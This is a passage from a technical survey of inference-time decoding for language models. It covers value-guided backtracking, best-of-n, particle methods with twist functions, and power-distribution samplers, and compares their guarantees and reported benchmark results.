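A second comparison measured the distribution more directly. It used 12 beginnings that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time, and it gave both decoders an exact final check. VGB had a lower error in the positions of the opening brackets in all 12 cases, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for ordinary guidance. But generating whole strings and discarding the wrong ones has no such error, and it took about 600 steps per correct string, compared with VGB's 420. VGB's theoretical advantage over this method grows exponentially with length, so it was still modest at 16 new characters.

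### Tests with a pretrained language model

The remaining experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and outputs of 32 tokens. In the first, the model wrote a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A program checked each finished test case, so every output was valid. The experiment tested whether these outputs had the right distribution.

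VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary guidance, a difference of about twice the margin of error. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects in the lists and in the share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%). VGB produced more valid test cases than ordinary guidance when the value network used an average of the language model's internal states over all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token.

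The other task was to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". The base model managed this in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual approach is to mask every token that contains an "e", which can force the model into awkward spellings, such as "two hamburgars" in one story.

VGB didn't need a trained value function here. Rohatgi and colleagues set V̂ to αⁿ for a prefix without an "e" and to zero for any other prefix. Here n is the number of tokens still to write, and α is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. If m is the total probability of next tokens without an "e", the odds of moving forward instead of back are m to α. With α = 0.3, the walk goes forward 75% of the time when m is 90%, but only 14% of the time when m is 5%. It therefore tends to back out of prefixes where nearly every natural continuation contains an "e".

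In a comparison of 1,000 stories from each method, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's more coherent over a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher average log-probabilities. The improvement in log-probability increased as the texts grew from 8 to 32 tokens. The win rate rose between 8 and 16 tokens and then stayed about the same. This is some evidence that backtracking helps more on longer texts, but 32 tokens is only about one sentence. None of these experiments shows what happens with large models or with answers of hundreds of tokens, which would also take far more steps.

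### Faster walks

Many of VGB's steps go back and forth over the same tokens. Momentum reduces this by making the walk more likely to continue in its current direction, without changing its long-run proportions. On the first bracket test, it cut the average number of steps from 393 to 78 and raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4%. But on the 12 beginnings, the distribution was no better than with ordinary guidance, probably because the walk stops at the first finished text, which need not follow the long-run proportions.

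If the aim is to find one correct answer, much simpler backtracking is enough. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies algorithms that can return to any earlier partial solution. The algorithm that is fastest on average keeps one partial solution and repeatedly generates a next step from it. It accepts the step if that lowers the expected number of further steps to the goal, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and each attempt at a step has an even chance of leading to a dead end. This method generates 40 steps on average, while complete solutions written without backtracking succeed about once in a million attempts.

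The optimal rule requires knowing the expected number of steps exactly. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that small errors in an unfavourable pattern can make an efficient search impossible, although independent random errors are manageable. They tested a practical version on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It solved 81% of the puzzles using an average of 15,300 tokens, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree-of-Thoughts, an established search method. The 81% is the best of two runs, which biases the comparison in favour of their method.

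### Changing any token

VGB can delete only the latest token. To change the third token of a 100-token text, it must first remove the 97 that follow, and its walk keeps adding tokens back along the way. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction. A masked diffusion model starts with every position blank and can fill them in any order, so the walk can fill or blank any position. A further setting makes the walk more likely to blank a token whose removal raises the estimated value.

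Applying VGB's weights unchanged to this larger set of moves makes the walk exponentially slow. Jeon and colleagues correct this with a factor that balances the moves in each direction and depends on how many positions are filled. They prove that the number of steps then grows as the square of the length, under assumptions like those of the first VGB theorem.

The new walk repaired faulty bracket strings with near-perfect accuracy in substantially fewer moves than the left-to-right version. A variant with momentum also earned higher rewards than best-of-n for the same computation on Sudoku puzzles and on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. The value for Sudoku measured only whether the grid had broken a rule yet, not whether the puzzle could still be completed. These gains come from structured problems with reliable final checks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary prose.

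*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to image generation and planning. It reports better results than its baselines, but finds that errors in the values can slow the walk and that the computation needed to obtain the values can cancel the gains when little is available.

All these walks take one step at a time, but the hardware that runs language models is most efficient when it processes many texts at once. Particle methods take advantage of this, and Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether they could match VGB's guarantees. Each time VGB leaves the empty prefix, it explores a small tree of prefixes before it returns. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that these trees have the same distribution as the ones that a certain particle method grows from its starting texts, so N starting texts correspond to N of VGB's trips from the empty prefix and back.

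## Choosing among whole candidates: best-of-n and particle methods

A decoder that backtracks still needs a score for every unfinished text. It is simpler to sample several whole texts from the base model, then score them and choose among them. Particle methods compromise by extending several texts at once and dropping the weaker ones along the way.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, the exact method from the first section, draws whole texts from the base model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). If no text has a reward above r_max, that probability can be exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).

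The decoder generates exp(r_max/β)/Z texts on average for each one it keeps. This number is the largest ratio of tilted to base probability for any text, and it occurs at the top reward. In the two-token tree with β = 1, it is 20.1/4.46, or about 4.5.

The number of texts needed can be far higher when good ones are rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this number can be exponential in r_max/β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 texts.

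The number of samples needed can also grow exponentially with length. In the earlier example with strings of H bits, the reward was the share of 1s and β was 1/H. That tilt only raises the probability of a 1 from 50% to 73%, a ratio of 1.46. But the ratios multiply across bits, so the string of all 1s is about 1.46ᴴ times as likely under the tilted model as under the base model. Rejection sampling therefore needs about 2,000 attempts per accepted string of 20 bits, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 100 bits.

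### How close best-of-n comes to the tilt

Best-of-n writes n texts and keeps the one with the highest reward, so its cost is known in advance. Suppose that no two texts tie and that each is very improbable. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's texts that score below y. Best-of-n returns y if one of the n texts is y and the other n − 1 score lower, which has a probability of about

n p(y) F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = n p(y) exp((n − 1) log F(y)).

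Best-of-n is therefore also a tilt of the base model, with log F(y) in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). It uses only the ranking of the texts, so a text at the 99th percentile gets the same boost whether its reward is a tenth of a point or ten points above the median.

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹) over the texts that best-of-n returns. The average of log F(y) over those texts is −1/n, so the divergence is

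log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence from the base model is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each further unit requires sampling nearly three times as many texts.

This formula is only an upper bound if some texts are fairly probable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves this using the fact that best-of-n can multiply a text's probability by at most (1 − (1 − p(y))ⁿ)/p(y). That factor is close to n for a rare text, but it never exceeds 1/p(y). The formula is also too high when many texts have the same reward. If 10% of sampled texts pass a pass-or-fail check, best-of-100 nearly always returns a passing text, so its divergence is about log 10, or 2.3, whereas the formula gives 3.6.

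Best-of-n comes fairly close to the tilted distribution in the two-token tree. With n = 6, its average reward is 2.23, compared with 2.24 for the full tilt at β = 1. Its KL divergence is 0.84 (the formula gives 0.96), compared with 0.74 for the full tilt. It therefore scores 1.39 on the objective J, against a maximum of 1.50. Tilting only the second token scored 1.14.

### Why a flawed reward makes large n harmful

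Larger values of n also give the decoder more chances to find a mistake in the reward model. Suppose that 10% of the base model's answers are good and earn a score of 1, while the rest are worthless and earn 0. The reward model makes one mistake: one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 2. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with these probabilities:

| n | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
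| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

Huang and colleagues analyse this in general. They compare best-of-n with any other way π of writing texts and ask how much true reward it loses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the base model's texts, and let C be the average of π(y)/p(y) over texts from π. If n is large enough for best-of-n to compete with π, its loss is at most a constant times

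r_max C log(r_max/ε)/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good text, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a text that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow as fast as the second term, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example above, ε is 0.02 because the mistake is rare, but ε√n still reaches 1 at n = 2,500.

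Their remedy replaces the exponential tilt with a linear one. It gives each text the probability

p(y) max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the average reward minus a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in a text's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The decoder uses n sampled texts to estimate λ and then applies rejection sampling.

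In the example with β = 0.1, the overrated answers make up 0.2% of the linear tilt's output and would make up 96% of the exponential tilt's. Sampling from the linear tilt also takes less compute, because the number of texts it needs grows roughly as r_max/β instead of exp(r_max/β). For a fixed β, the linear tilt's guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using up to 8,192 answers per question. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the linear tilt left it about the same. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the linear tilt by 12.4%. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the linear tilt had the higher average in eight of twelve cases, but many of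 the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favours the linear tilt because the researchers chose its best β but kept n at 8,192. The experiments show that a large n can lower accuracy when the reward model is weak, but they are weaker evidence that the linear tilt beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Growing several texts together

Best-of-n spends as much on a text that went wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. A particle method moves that effort to more promising texts. It starts with N empty texts of equal weight and uses a prefix score V̂, an estimate of the prefix value V. It then repeats four steps:

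1. Extend: the base model adds a token, or a block of tokens, to each text.
2. Weight: the decoder multiplies each text's weight by V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Check: it divides the weights by their total to get W₁, …, W_N, then computes the effective sample size, 1/(W₁² + … + W_N²).
4. Copy: if the effective sample size is below a threshold, often N/2, the decoder draws N texts from the current ones with probabilities W₁, …, W_N and resets their weights to be equal. It can draw the same text several times.

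The effective sample size is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. Here is an example with four partial solutions to a mathematics problem, where V̂ estimates the chance of reaching the right answer:

| | V̂ after block 1 | Weight | V̂ after block 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.90 | 0.750 |
| Text 2 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
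| Text 3 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Text 4 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
| Effective sample size | | 2.9 | | 1.7 |

After the first block, the effective sample size is above the threshold of 2, so the four texts continue. After the second block it has fallen to 1.7, so the decoder copies texts. If it draws the four texts independently, all four will be copies of text 1 about 32% of the time. A common alternative, systematic resampling, sets the number of copies of each text to N times its weight, rounded up or down at random. Text 1 then gets exactly three copies, and text 2 has a 50% chance of getting the fourth.

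Once all the texts are finished, the decoder draws one according to the weights. If the aim is a single correct answer, it usually takes the text with the highest score instead.

### How a doomed prefix takes over

Suppose text 1 contains an arithmetic mistake that the scorer missed, so the text can't reach the right answer. Text 2 is sound, and its actual chance of reaching the right answer is 60%. After systematic resampling, at least three of the four texts contain the mistake.

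Even if text 2 survives the first round of copying, it can be removed in the next. Copying has made the four weights equal. Suppose the scorer still gives 0.90 to each copy of text 1 after the next block, but lowers text 2 from 0.15 to 0.05. The copies keep their weights, while text 2's weight falls by two-thirds, to 10% of the new total. The effective sample size is still 3.6 out of 4, because the formula counts the three copies as different texts. A decoder with a threshold of 2 would not copy yet, but one that copies after every block would have a 60% chance of removing text 2, even with systematic resampling. Every remaining text would then start with the same mistake, and no later score could bring text 2 back. Best-of-4 would have let text 2 finish, and a reliable check of the final answers could then have picked it.

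### Twist functions

An accurate V̂ would have prevented this by giving text 1 a weight of zero. In particle methods, a function that adjusts the weights of unfinished texts in this way is called a twist function. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines the optimal twist as the expected final score given the prefix, which for the tilted distribution is V. This twist minimises the variance of the weights. Since V is generally too hard to compute, designers write a twist by hand or train a network to approximate V. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues trained networks as twists in 2024 and applied them to tasks such as controlling toxicity and writing reviews with a given sentiment.

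The method targets the same distribution even when the twist is poor. Over a whole text, the intermediate scores cancel, so the ratios V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix) multiply to V̂(finished text)/V̂(empty prefix). As N grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution if V̂ is exact for finished texts and never zero for a prefix that can still succeed. With a limited number of texts, however, the output is biased, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, and the twist determines which prefixes survive.

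If V̂ is the same for every unfinished text, the weights stay equal until the end. The method then generates N complete texts and draws one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which is a softer version of best-of-n.

### How many texts a particle method needs

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* gives a bound on the total variation distance between a particle method's output and the tilted distribution:

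√(H² C (D + 1)/N).

H is the number of steps, and C is the largest ratio of tilted to base probability for a single step. D measures how far V̂ is from V on average over texts from the tilted distribution, and is zero when V̂ is exact. Rejection sampling depends instead on the ratio for the whole text. For the strings of 100 bits with exact values, the bound guarantees a distance below 0.1 with about 1.5 million particles, whereas rejection sampling needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts per accepted string.

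With exact values, though, token-by-token guidance samples the same strings exactly using a single text. The particle method does worse because it extends every text with the base model and applies V̂ only afterwards. The paper proves that even with exact values, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to √H. To fix this, the paper applies rejection sampling to each extension. The decoder picks one of the current texts at random, extends it, and keeps the result with probability proportional to V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix), repeating until it has N texts. With exact values, this version needs only one particle.

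A particle method also runs well on parallel hardware because it can process all its texts at once. It can finish in H rounds, whereas backtracking needs about H² sequential steps.

The paper proves that when the values are wrong by a constant factor, no particle method without look-ahead can succeed with a fixed number of particles at every length. The proven minimum grows only as log H/(4 log log H), where H is the number of steps. This is about 1.3 for a million steps, so the result matters more for theory than for choosing N.

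One experiment measured the sampling error directly, using Qwen3-0.6B answering one prompt as the base distribution and the same model answering a different prompt as the target. The exact value of any prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and the researchers could add controlled errors to it. With 2 to 128 particles, the particle method came closer to the target than token-by-token guidance or best-of-n for the same running time. Best-of-n was at a disadvantage because it is designed to find the highest reward, not to match a distribution.

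On MATH500, the particle method was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems when both used 32 texts. But better value estimates did not reliably lead to more correct answers. On ten of the problems, the researchers made the scorer's judgments sharper or milder. Sharper judgments often increased the estimated error in the distribution while also raising accuracy. The researchers suspect that harsh scores remove wrong solutions effectively, even though they also remove some correct ones. Losing correct solutions is a problem for a sampler meant to reproduce every kind of correct solution, but it matters less to a user who needs only one.

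### Keeping the population varied

Harsh scores can also remove texts that should have been kept. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers for mathematical reasoning are overconfident early in a solution. It compared a scorer's judgments of 1,000-token partial solutions with the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and the scores were consistently too high. The early scores contained little information about the final answer, yet they varied enough for a few texts to take over the population.

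Their first repair flattens the weights when variety is low. During the first half of the solution, whenever the effective sample size falls to half of N or less, the decoder applies a temperature of

(N / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. In one of their examples, four texts have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives an effective sample size of 1.08. Four independent draws would all pick the first text 85% of the time. At the start of a solution, the temperature would be 3.7, and the weights would become 0.52, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15.

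The second repair adds a one-step look-ahead before copying. The decoder extends each text by one step, scores the result, multiplies the text's weight by that score and discards the extra step. This can expose a text that is about to go wrong, but only if the problem lowers the score one step later. The look-ahead was active in 10% to 12% of steps, so it added little computation.

On the 2025 AIME, flattening the weights raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 19.8% to 25.1%, averaged over runs with 2 to 32 texts. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 21.6% with the ordinary particle method and 21.0% with flattening. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Giannone and colleagues averaged over five runs, but that does not remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

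With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 20.4% with the ordinary method, 25.0% with flattening, and 25.6% with flattening and look-ahead together. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 18.6%, 20.8% and 23.0%. On both exams, adding look-ahead raised accuracy by less than one extra correct problem would.

The extra steps take time, so comparing methods with equal numbers of texts flatters the more elaborate ones. Giannone and colleagues also timed the methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME:

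| Method | Texts | Average time per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 16 | 58 seconds | 13% |
| Best-of-n | 32 | 117 seconds | 10% |
| Particle method | 16 | 97 seconds | 10% |
| Particle method | 32 | 198 seconds | 13% |
| With flattening | 16 | 125 seconds | 20% |
| With flattening | 32 | 272 seconds | 20% |

In about two minutes, flattening with 16 texts solved six of the 30 problems and best-of-32 solved three. The ordinary particle method did no better than best-of-n in the same time. With only two or four texts, flattening solved about one problem, compared with two for the ordinary method. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that flattening helps most when computation is scarce.

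These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that sharper scores often helped on MATH500. AIME solutions have many more steps, so an early mistake in copying can do more harm, and flattening applies only in the first half. Flattening also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 60.3% to 66.3% on a sample of 128 MATH500 problems. No experiment has compared sharpening and flattening with the same model, scorer and problems.

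### Prefix-only weights and look-ahead weights

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues distinguish two ways to weight an unfinished text. A prefix-only weight is the product of the text's reward factors so far. A look-ahead weight is that product times L, the average of the factors still to come.

They prove that the look-ahead weight predicts a text's final weight with the lowest possible average squared error. Suppose a prefix has a weight of 1 so far, and its final weight will be 0 or 4 with equal probability. Then L = 2, and predicting 2 gives an average squared error of 4, while the prefix-only prediction of 1 gives 5. In general, prefix-only weights add an error equal to the average of (prefix-only weight)² × (L − 1)². Estimating L from J rollouts adds an error proportional to 1/J.

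The tested decoder uses look-ahead more sparingly than this theory suggests. It grows 16 texts in blocks and copies them according to weights based only on their prefixes. It then tries to rewrite the last block of each low-reward duplicate. It estimates the future of the old and new versions with two rollouts each, then accepts the new version at random, with a higher chance if its estimated future is better. The copying and rewriting steps aim for slightly different distributions, so the output does not exactly follow either.

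These are the percentages of problems solved on MATH500 and on HumanEval's programming tasks:

| Model and test | Base model | Best-of-n | Prefix-only particles | Rewriting with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
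| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 |

The full method gained 2.6 to 15.3 points over prefix-only particles. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gained 3.6 to 6.1 points. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, however, plain low-temperature sampling scored slightly higher on GPQA than the full method, at 43.0% against 42.4%.

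Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit these gains to look-ahead, but the prefix-only version also lacks the rewriting step. Rewriting a weak duplicate could help even without rollouts, since it restores some of the variety that copying removes. Testing a version that rewrites blocks using prefix-only scores would show how much look-ahead contributes.

The gap between best-of-n and the particle methods is also hard to interpret because, at least in the comparison of token use, best-of-n ranked solutions by log-probability under the model, while the particle methods used a reward. For programming tasks, that reward came from running unit tests, and unit tests also determined whether a solution counted as correct.

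That comparison varied the number of texts from 2 to 128 on 82 HumanEval tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-n and prefix-only particles both stopped improving after 16 texts, at about 73%. The full method kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per task, so extra tokens alone do not explain its lead over these two methods. But 144,000 tokens would also be enough for at least 46 independent solutions, even at the maximum length of 3,072 tokens. Running the unit tests on each solution and keeping one that passes would be a much stronger form of best-of-n.

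Rollouts account for part of this computation. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) trains a small predictor to replace them in a particle method that, like Power-SMC, targets the power distribution.

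## Sampling a model's own most likely texts: a test of look-ahead

The results of most comparisons so far depend on both how well a decoder takes later tokens into account and how well its reward model scores texts. The power distribution lets us study look-ahead without a reward model. It raises the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α above 1 and renormalises once, so it favours the texts that the model was already most likely to write.

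### A tilt that needs no reward model

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, derive the power distribution as a tilted distribution whose reward is a multiple of the text's own log-probability. In the simplest form, r(y) = log p(y) and β = 1/(α − 1), which gives

p(y) exp(r(y)/β) = p(y) × p(y)^(α−1) = p(y)^α.

A power of 2 corresponds to β = 1. Most of the experiments use a power of 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3.

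The base model gives the exact reward of any finished text, so nobody has to train a scorer. But the decoder still needs the prefix value V, which depends on every text that could follow. With this reward, the exact next-token rule chooses token a after prefix x with a probability proportional to

p(a | x)^α ζ(xa),

where ζ(xa) is the sum of p(rest | xa)^α over all possible ways to finish the text. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, point out that the first factor alone is ordinary low-temperature sampling with T = 1/α. All the look-ahead is in ζ.

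If a token has only one possible ending, ζ is 1. If it has N equally likely endings, ζ is N × (1/N)^α, or 1/N^(α−1). With α = 4, having ten equally likely endings cuts a token's weight to a thousandth of what it would be with one ending.

### Adding before or after taking powers

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) explain that low temperature and the power distribution apply the same two operations in a different order. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a token, then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α before adding.

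Suppose that a model can write only three texts: *ab* with probability 0.45, and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.275 each. The base model starts with *a* 45% of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each first letter. This gives weights of 0.45² = 0.2025 for *a* and (0.275 + 0.275)² = 0.3025 for *b*, so it starts with *a* 40% of the time. The power distribution squares the probability of each full text before adding. This gives weights of 0.2025 for *a* and 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.1513 for *b*, so it starts with *a* 57% of the time. With α = 4, *a* comes first 31% of the time under low-temperature sampling and 78% under the power distribution.

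Low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can almost completely disagree on the first token. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove this for two-token texts in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up with the same main title. Suppose the base model starts with a 10% of the time and b 90% of the time. After a, it has only one possible second token, while after b it picks evenly among 10,000. With α = 2, low temperature starts with a about 1% of the time, and the power distribution does so about 99% of the time.

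In the earlier example of a model starting an explanation, "The" led to 60 vague texts, each with a probability of 1%, and six of them were correct. "Because" led to two clear, correct texts, each with a probability of 20%. The base model is therefore correct 46% of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with "Because" 31% of the time and is correct 38% of the time, which is worse than the base model without sharpening. Sampling from the power distribution starts with "Because" 93% of the time and is correct 94% of the time.

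That example suits the power distribution because the clear explanations are also the most probable individual texts. Ji and colleagues use a similar example, in which a model works out 2 + 2 by guessing (60% of the time) or planning (40%). Guessing gives the right answer 55% of the time and planning 95%. With α = 4, sampling from the power distribution gives the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 74% for low-temperature sampling. But if guessing always led to the same wrong answer, that text would have a probability of 0.6, and sampling from the power distribution would produce it 86% of the time, because the factor ζ measures how concentrated the continuations are, whether or not they are correct.

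### Rewriting from a random position

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s for distributions whose normalising constant is unknown. Their decoder works as follows:

1. It extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at temperature 1/α.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on, at the same temperature.
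3. It accepts the new version with probability min(1, A). Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times before adding the next block.

The acceptance ratio is

A = (p(new)/p(old))^α × g(old)/g(new),

where g is the probability that low-temperature sampling writes the part after the cut. The first factor favours the more probable text. The other corrects for the low-temperature sampler's habit of proposing some versions more often than others.

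Low-temperature sampling divides by a step total, N(x) = Σ p(a | x)^α, at every token. The powers in A cancel, leaving the product of the step totals along the new version divided by the product along the old one. These totals don't cancel under token-by-token rules, and the acceptance step corrects exactly that error. In the example with α = 2, the step total is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The decoder always accepts a change from ba or bb to ab, but accepts the reverse only half the time. After many rewrites, the probability that the text starts with a is 57%.

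Here are some of Karan and Du's results, as percentages of problems solved. The last column is for versions of the models that had reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
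| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

These results attracted attention because many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes models favour solutions they could already write. In these tests, a frozen model came within four points of the trained one on MATH500 and beat it on programming. The comparison with Phi-3.5-mini means little, since training barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

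The important comparison for look-ahead is with low-temperature sampling, which doesn't account for later tokens and needs no extra computation. It produces 60% to 80% of the improvement in every row. Rewriting adds 3 to 15 points, and on MATH500 it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### Rollouts and particles

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. Since ζ is the average of p(rest)^(α−1) over the base model's continuations, a decoder can estimate it by sampling some continuations and averaging this quantity over them. Their decoder takes the eight most probable candidates and samples eight rollouts from each. The tested version works in blocks of 192 tokens, because rollouts for every token would take too long.

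The estimates of ζ are correct on average, but the next-token probabilities computed from them are not, because they involve dividing one estimate by another. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with a jackknife correction. This repeats the calculation, leaving out one rollout at a time, and combines the results so that the largest part of the bias cancels. Without the correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29%.

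On MATH500, the rollout method solved 70.8% of the problems with Qwen2.5-7B, close to Karan and Du's 70.6%. On HumanEval it scored 75.6% against their 62.2%. It took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 2.5 minutes for rewriting. Low temperature did better in one case, scoring 43.0% with DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA's science questions, compared with 36.4% for the rollout method. On a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the rollout method gained only one to three points over ordinary sampling.

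*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a particle method that grows 64 texts in parallel at temperature 1/α and multiplies each text's weight by the step total N(x) at every token. The paper proves that this temperature is the best choice for a rule that uses only the tokens written so far. At this temperature, each weight update depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are at that step, not on which token the decoder draws.

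Power-SMC does not estimate what comes after the current token. In the three-text example, 40% of its texts start with a, and after the first token all the weights are equal. After the second token, the texts that start with b lose half their weight, so those that start with a hold 57% of the total. This correction is right but comes one step late, and in a long text the decoder may already have dropped the better beginning. To reduce this risk, Azizi and colleagues raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 76.2% with the gradual increase and 74.0% without it. Accuracy was 72.6% when the decoder never replaced low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones.

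With Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC solved 71.5% of MATH500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while rewriting took 28 times as long. Choosing the most probable of 64 complete texts solved 67.0%, but those texts were sampled from the base model without lowering the temperature, so Power-SMC started from better candidates.

### Cutting at decision points

A random cut usually comes too late to change the approach. If a model chooses its method of proof at token 10 of a 500-token solution, only 2% of random cuts go back that far, and after the rest the model rewrites only details of the same proof.

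Zhou and colleagues keep Karan and Du's sampler but choose the cuts differently. They compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position and make the chance of a cut proportional to the fourth power of its most recent rise. They never cut where the entropy falls. They use the rise rather than the entropy itself because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. An extra factor in the acceptance ratio keeps the target distribution the same.

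Zhou and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which every solution contains k equally important decisions and entropy rises only at those points. They prove that the number of rewrites their sampler needs grows in proportion to k. With random cuts, the number grows at least in proportion to T/b, where T is the length of the text and b is the position of the first decision. For a solution of 1,000 tokens with five decisions, the first at token 10, k is 5 and T/b is 100.

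For real solutions, Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether each cut fell at a point where the solution could have continued in a substantively different way. It judged that 19.6% of the new sampler's cuts on MATH500 did, compared with 5.6% of random cuts. On HumanEval the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Most of the new sampler's cuts still fell elsewhere, but on both benchmarks its share at such points was more than three times that of random cuts.

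Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.4% to 71.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With Qwen3-8B-Base it rose only from 79.5% to 80.2%, a gain that could be due to chance.

These experiments also make the speed claims for the faster methods less certain. Azizi and colleagues measured time with standard software that isn't designed for fast generation. Zhou and colleagues used an optimised system and found that Power-SMC and both forms of rewriting took about the same time, while the rollout method took nearly twice as long. All of these methods were about ten times slower than low-temperature sampling.

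### Whether the samplers reach their target

With unlimited computation, all these samplers would draw from the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues argue that with realistic amounts the samplers don't come close to that distribution, and that they work simply by keeping the most probable candidates and discarding the rest.

Suppose two rollouts from the same candidate token have log-probabilities of −60 and −70. With α = 4, they contribute e⁻¹⁸⁰ and e⁻²¹⁰ to the estimate of ζ, so the first counts about ten trillion times as much as the second. An average over eight rollouts is therefore effectively the largest contribution divided by eight. The decoder picks the candidate with the most probable single rollout, whereas ζ should account for all possible continuations.

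Power-SMC has a related problem. Talwar and colleagues found that with 64 texts and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each round of copying. By the end, the texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. On the problem they examined, the outputs also had nearly the same log-probabilities whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, whereas under the true power distribution the log-probabilities would rise with α.

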